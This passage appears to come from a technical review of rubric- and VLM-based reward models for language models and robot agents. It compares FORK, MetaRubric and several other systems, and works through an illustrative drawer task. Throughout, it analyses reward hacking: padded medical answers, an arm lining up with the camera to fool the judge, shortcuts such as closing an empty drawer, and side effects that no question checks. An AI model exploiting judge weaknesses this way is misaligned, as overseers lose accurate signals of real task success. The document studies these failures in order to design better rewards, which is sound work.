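$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2P+C}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.2 scores 0.32, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5, so high recall can no longer make up for low precision.

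| Medical reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained model | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Standard rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| With two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK ($\beta=1$) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK lowered recall by about three points but greatly raised the preference rate. The paper's abstract reports a rise from 10.6% to 68.0%, but the 10.6% is the rate for a different method that adds criteria during training. Simply rewarding the judge's overall preference produced a preference rate nearly as high as FORK's, though the answers covered less of the required content.

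The preference rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues used Mahmoud and colleagues' prompt for these figures and then tried another. Under the second prompt, FORK's rate rose from 68.0% to 84.8%, but the rate for a variant that writes new precision criteria during training rose much more, from 14.3% to 65.2%. They didn't report the standard reward's rate under that prompt. The claim that standard rubric training makes answers worse overall therefore rests partly on one prompt, although the drop in the physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also supports it.

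FORK also needs many more judgements per answer, and judgements of whether a sentence is necessary are unreliable. The model that graded answers in training had a correlation of only 0.53 with three frontier models on these judgements, so Ryu and colleagues calculate necessity from shared credit instead of asking for it directly.

The counterpart for a robot or computer-use agent would be to ask whether each action was needed. That might catch an agent that puts an unwanted item in a shopping cart, but it could also penalize a robot for the extra movements it needs to recover from a mistake. Nobody appears to have tested this.

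### Revising the criteria during training

To address undeserved credit, Fan and Yoon change the rubric as the model learns. In MetaRubric, the judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts, so general remarks shouldn't earn credit for missing content.

After each stage of training, the system raises the weights of the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, within limits that keep minor criteria below essential ones. A language model also proposes clearer wording for criteria, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The system accepts new wording only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on held-out answers and a separate check finds that the meaning is the same.

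Fan and Yoon measured accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. This test doesn't depend on a judge's opinion of the writing.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed rubric | Best of three other algorithms | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The reported gains of 6.0 to 20.4 points are over GRPO. The gains over the best of the other algorithms are 0.2 to 1.8 points, and 0.2 points is one question on a 500-question test. Each result comes from one training run.

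MetaRubric also changes several things at once. It trains on altered versions of the prompts and adds a reward when a small model can answer factual questions from the response alone. The best evidence for the revisions comes from HealthBench-Hard, where Qwen3-4B scored 13.02 with the full method. Freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered the score by 3.17 points to 9.85, below ordinary GRPO's 10.56. But a model trained from the start with the final, revised rubric scored only 9.04, barely above the untrained model's 8.83. Fan and Yoon conclude that the timing of the revisions matters. Each result comes from a single run, so some of the difference could be chance.

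The check on meaning keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does, but it also stops revisions from adding missing requirements. MetaRubric deals with omissions by lowering the whole reward for answers that make unsupported claims or are irrelevant, incoherent or padded. All these checks require extra model calls throughout training.

### An arm that lined up with the camera

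A student project from a 2025 Stanford course had a similar problem with a simulated robot. The students used Gemma-3, a VLM, to score images of an arm that had to reach a red target, with a single reward rather than a list of questions.

The VLM judged sideways distance fairly well but not depth. The correlation between the reward and the gripper's true closeness to the target was 0.6 when the gripper moved parallel to the image, but −0.2 when it moved towards or away from the camera. After training, more than 80% of the arm's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight. The gripper looked close to the target in the image but was often well in front of or behind it, and the arm succeeded in only 7% of attempts.

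The students then trained with a front view in half of the simulated environments and a side view in the other half. Success rose to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended fairly near the target. They studied the exploit in only one environment, so the numbers may not hold for other tasks.

Splitting the task into separate questions would probably not have fixed this. A VLM that answers "Is the gripper level with the target?" and "Is the gripper touching the target?" from the same camera view can get both wrong for the same reason.

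## One drawer task under five combination rules

The same answers can produce very different rewards, depending on the combination rule. The drawer task is small enough to work this out by hand. Suppose that a judge checks "put the cup in the drawer and close it" with three questions:

- Is the cup in the drawer?
- Is the drawer closed?
- Is the gripper empty?

This example assumes that each question has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.05, and that errors are independent. All the scores and odds for this task are illustrative calculations, not measurements. One of the robot's two attempts succeeds. In the other, it closes the empty drawer and leaves the cup on the table, so two of the three conditions hold. In the first version of the example, the drawer has a glass front, so the judge can always see whether the cup is inside.

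### All conditions or an average

Under the all-must-hold rule, the success passes with probability $0.95^3\approx0.857$. The failure passes only if the judge wrongly answers yes about the cup and correctly answers yes to the other two questions, which has probability $0.05\times0.95^2\approx0.045$. An equally weighted average gives the success an expected score of 0.95 and the failure $(0.05+0.95+0.95)/3=0.65$.

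If errors can be correlated in any way, the success has a probability between 0.85 and 0.95 of passing the strict rule, and the failure has a probability between 0 and 0.05. The average's expected scores stay at 0.95 for the success and 0.65 for the failure, because the expectation of a sum doesn't depend on how its parts are correlated.

A threshold can turn the average into a verdict, but two yeses out of three would be too low, since the failed attempt reaches it 91% of the time. When Rosset and colleagues needed a yes or no from people's rubric scores, they counted 0.8 and above as a success. With three equally weighted questions, that threshold requires three yeses. Adding easy questions makes a fixed threshold easier for a failed attempt to pass. With six questions, an attempt that leaves the cup on the table but meets the other five conditions scores 0.83 and passes.

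### What a practising robot would learn

A robot that is still learning ends its attempts in many other ways. Suppose that the drawer starts open, the cup starts on the table, and the judge scores only the final state:

| How the attempt ends | All must hold | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Robot does nothing | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| Cup in the gripper, drawer open | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| Cup on the table, drawer closed | 0.045 | 0.65 |
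| Cup in the drawer, drawer open | 0.045 | 0.65 |
| Cup in the drawer, drawer closed | 0.857 | 0.95 |

The average gives partial credit, but it can fall when the robot makes progress. The robot has to pick up the cup to complete the task, yet if it ends its attempt holding the cup, it scores 0.30 less than if it had never moved, because its gripper is no longer empty. Half credit for progress, as Kim and colleagues give in Web-Shepherd, would reduce this loss but not remove it. With perfect answers, "in progress" for the cup would bring the score to 0.17, still below the 0.33 for doing nothing.

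Closing the empty drawer is also a tempting shortcut. Suppose that the robot can do this reliably, while a real attempt succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves everything as it was. Under the average, the real attempt is worth more only if

$$0.95q+0.35(1-q)>0.65,$$

so the robot must already succeed more than half the time. Under all-must-hold, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5%. A robot with a 20% success rate would therefore have reason to keep practising the full task under the strict rule and to settle for the shortcut under the average.

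Weighting the questions can help here. If the cup question gets 80% of the weight, the shortcut scores 0.23 and the threshold for $q$ falls to 11%. But someone has to know beforehand which condition is hard, and in the medical experiment described earlier, different weights recovered almost none of the lost quality.

The strict rule gives a sparse reward, though. If the robot never gets the cup into the drawer, it is rarely rewarded, and any reward it does get is a mistake.

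### Taking the lowest confidence

A judge can also report its confidence that each condition holds, with the lowest value used as the reward. If it reports 0.95 after every yes and 0.05 after every no, this is the all-must-hold rule on a different scale, so the two rules rank all policies in the same order. The expected score is $0.05+0.9P$, where $P$ is the probability of three yeses. This gives 0.82 for the success and 0.09 for the failure.

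The minimum behaves differently when confidence is graded rather than yes or no. As the cup gets closer to the drawer, the lowest value might rise from 0.1 to 0.4, which gives the robot a useful signal before any answer changes to yes. But the signal comes only from the condition with the lowest confidence. At the start, the cup and drawer conditions are both at 0.05, so closing the drawer doesn't raise the minimum until the cup's confidence has also risen.

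The minimum is also an upper bound on the probability that the whole task succeeded, so it can overstate that probability. With three confidences of 0.9, the probability that all three conditions hold can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.9, and it is 0.73 if they are independent. The progress estimates in *RM-VLM* have a similar bias.

### A solid drawer front

If the front is solid instead of glass and the camera shows only the cabinet, the success and the failure end with the same image, so the judge must answer yes about the cup equally often in both cases. If it defaults to yes when the cup isn't visible, answering yes 95% of the time, both attempts pass all-must-hold with probability 0.857. If it always answers no, neither attempt passes. The average and the minimum can't distinguish the attempts either.

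A third option is to give no answer. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that verifies the work of computer-use agents, abstains when a recording contains no evidence for a requirement. It can collect more evidence if it has access to the live environment and someone can instrument it. In the drawer task, abstaining avoids a false reward, but it also denies the reward to a robot that succeeded. The robot could reopen the drawer to check, but that would undo part of the task.

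Ordered stages solve the problem by letting the system ask about the cup earlier. The first stage ends when the cup is in the open drawer, and the second ends when the drawer is closed and the gripper is empty. If the system asks about the cup in the last frame before the drawer closes and asks the other two questions at the end, the scores return to 0.857 and 0.045. This works because an object can enter the drawer only while it is open, and stays inside when it closes. Someone wrote this into *RM-VLM*'s list of physical constraints.

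Remembering that the cup was once inside isn't enough, because the robot could take it out again and close the empty drawer. Remembering the first yes also makes a false positive more likely. If the system asks about the cup in 20 frames and moves to the second stage at the first yes, it will move on with probability $1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$ even if the cup never leaves the table. With 60 frames this rises to 0.95, so the robot could earn the reward by leaving the drawer open, waiting and then closing it.

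The fix is a transition back to the first stage whenever the judge sees that the cup isn't in the drawer. *RM-VLM* instructs its language model to add such a transition for every condition that can become false again, and to make each transition depend only on that condition. In the drawer task, a "no" about a hidden cup would then send the machine back after a successful attempt. *RM-VLM*'s rule about unseen cubes avoids this. A designer could also ignore answers about the cup while the drawer is closed.

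When the rule can return to an earlier stage, waiting for one false yes is no longer a useful strategy, as long as the judge's errors are independent. Closing the drawer takes several frames, and a correct no in any of them resets the stage. But if the judge mistakes a shadow for the cup in all of those frames, the empty drawer still passes.

### Two yeses that share one mistake

A belief updated over time replaces the single answer with a probability. A yes multiplies the odds that the cup is in the drawer by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, here $0.95/0.05=19$. From even odds, one yes gives 19 to 1, or 95%. A second, independent yes gives $19\times19=361$ to 1, or 99.7%.

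Suppose instead that the second answer always repeats the first, because the same shadow is in both frames. It then adds no information, and the odds should stay at 19 to 1. Most real pairs of frames probably lie somewhere in between. If the second answer copies the first with probability $s$ and is otherwise independent, two yeses give odds of

$$\frac{0.95\,\bigl(s+0.95(1-s)\bigr)}{0.05\,\bigl(s+0.05(1-s)\bigr)}.$$

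| How often the second answer copies the first | Odds after two yeses |
|---|---|
| Never | 361 to 1 |
| 10% of the time | 125 to 1 |
| 50% of the time | 35 to 1 |
| Always | 19 to 1 |

A little copying between answers removes most of the benefit of a second answer, because an independent second mistake would be so rare. A filter that treats answers as independent, as *RM-VLM*'s does, would still give odds of 361 to 1.

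The same error matters more when the prior probability is low. *RM-VLM* gives some conditions a prior of 0.005 (odds of 1 to 199). One yes raises this to 9%. Counting a copied yes as a second, independent one raises it to 64%, assuming the condition has no chance of changing between the two frames. Since *RM-VLM* rewards the agent for increases in this probability, a robot that held a misleading pose for two frames would receive about seven times the reward that the evidence justifies.

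Using the same factor of 19 for all three questions is an assumption. The VLM accuracy reported in *RM-VLM* implies that a yes to "is the cube inside the drawer?" multiplies the odds by roughly 200, and a yes to "is the drawer open?" by less than 3. A belief update can give the second answer little weight, whereas a plain average counts both answers equally.

To compare this rule with the others, we start each condition at even odds and multiply the three final beliefs. With one answer per condition, the success has an expected score of $0.905^3\approx0.74$ and the failure $0.095\times0.905^2\approx0.08$. A second independent answer for each condition changes these scores to 0.85 and 0.05. The last column of the table, which compares all five rules, assumes that the judge answers yes about an unseen cup 95% of the time. It also assumes that the stages and the belief use answers about the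 cup only from frames in which the drawer is open.

| Combination rule (illustrative scores) | Success | Failure, glass front | Failure, solid front |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must hold | 0.857 | 0.045 | 0.857 |
| Average | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Minimum of confidences | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Ordered stages | 0.857 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Belief, one answer per condition | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Belief, two independent answers | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

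The belief distinguishes the cup from the drawer here only because it retains information from an earlier frame. If it used only the final image, it would do no better than the first three rules.

### The glass that no question mentions

Suppose the user also expects nothing else to fall over. In a third attempt, the robot puts the cup in the drawer, closes it and opens its gripper, but knocks a glass off the table on the way. All three conditions hold. If the answers depend only on those conditions, they have the same probabilities as after a clean success, so every rule in the table gives the two attempts the same expected score.

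Each answer is equally likely whether or not the glass broke, so it doesn't change the odds of a clean attempt, no matter how accurate the judge is.

Training could even favour the route that breaks the glass. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.74 after 30 steps and 0.67 after 40, so if the careful route takes ten steps longer, the agent learns to take the careless one.

With a fourth question, "is everything else still standing?", and the same error rates, the all-must-hold rule passes a clean success with probability 0.81 and the attempt with the broken glass with probability 0.04. Averaging the answers gives expected scores of 0.95 and 0.725, so the robot loses less than a quarter of a point for breaking the glass. But this question covers only things that fall over. A more general question about damage would probably be harder to answer. If it caught 70% of cases,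 the all-must-hold rule would still pass the attempt with the broken glass 26% of the time.

ViPlan (Merler et al.) describes a similar accident, in which a robot knocks over one bowl while moving another. The system rechecks its whole list of conditions whenever an answer differs from the planner's prediction. If the moved bowl arrives where it should, no answer differs, and nothing prompts the system to check the bowl that was knocked over. Even a full check can detect only changes that a condition on the list describes.

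Some judges of computer-use agents are asked directly about side effects. The judge in AgentRewardBench (2025), a set of 1,302 expert-labelled attempts described by Rosset and colleagues, answers three questions in one query: whether the agent succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. No judge based on a language model exceeded 70% precision on that benchmark. People may also disagree about which requirements count. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 attempts that the benchmark's experts had labelled successes and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines.

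### The systems side by side

The main systems differ in more than their combination rules:

| System | Source of the questions | Who answers | When | Combination rule | Check for missing questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGER, by Carta and colleagues | Masked words of the instruction | Model trained on demonstrations | Every step, until correct | Sum of confidence-weighted bonuses, subtracted after a success | None, but the environment checks success |
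| Read and Reward, by Wu and colleagues | Fixed templates applied to a game manual | Two language models | Before training | Plus or minus 5 for each object hit | None |
| ViPlan, by Merler and colleagues | Planner's conditions, through templates | VLM | At the start, and before and after each action | Every answer must match the plan | None; a mismatch repeats the same list |
| T²-VLM, by Zhao and colleagues | VLM, from the task and first image | VLM once, then a tracker and filter | First image, then every tracked frame | Weighted change in estimated completion | None as a rule; one example of a second query |
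| *RM-VLM* | Language model, from task descriptions; experts in the training runs | VLM, then a classifier trained on its answers | Recorded frames, then every step | Belief over ordered stages | Comparison with an expert's list |
| Demo2Reward | Search for a better instruction, using labelled demonstrations | VLM | Once per episode | The VLM's own single verdict | Only errors that appear in the demonstrations |
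| Web-Shepherd, by Kim and colleagues | Trained model, from the instruction | The same model | Before each action | Average, with half credit for progress | None |
| Universal Verifier, by Rosset and colleagues | Language model, from the instruction | VLM | After the attempt | Points-weighted average, plus a separate verdict on the outcome | Query about side effects, and the outcome verdict |
| Medical rubrics, by Mahmoud and colleagues | A rubric for each prompt | Language model | After each answer | Weighted share of criteria met | None in training; a panel compared answers without the rubric afterwards |

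Almost all of them fix the questions before seeing the attempt, so no question covers an unexpected accident such as the broken glass. The Universal Verifier is the only system in the table that looks for such accidents as part of its normal procedure. Even BabyAI's own check, which EAGER relies on, covers only the requirements its programmers wrote down.

The methods differ more in how they keep track of the past. ViPlan stores earlier answers in the planner's state, T²-VLM in its filter, and *RM-VLM* in its belief over stages. EAGER's answering model receives the whole trajectory. The Universal Verifier uses separate screenshots for each criterion, so it could check the cup in an early frame and the closed front in the last one. That would handle the solid drawer without explicit stages, but the verifier would still have to detect whether the robot took the cup out again between those two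 frames.

The systems also differ in whether meeting easy conditions can make up for failing a hard one. It can in Web-Shepherd, the medical rubrics and the Universal Verifier's process score, all of which would give some credit for closing an empty drawer. The Universal Verifier's separate outcome verdict should reject that attempt. If the VLM correctly answered that the cup was still on the table, ViPlan's planner would keep looking for a way to move it. In *RM-VLM*, a machine with the two stages above would stay in the first and give no reward for the closed drawer.
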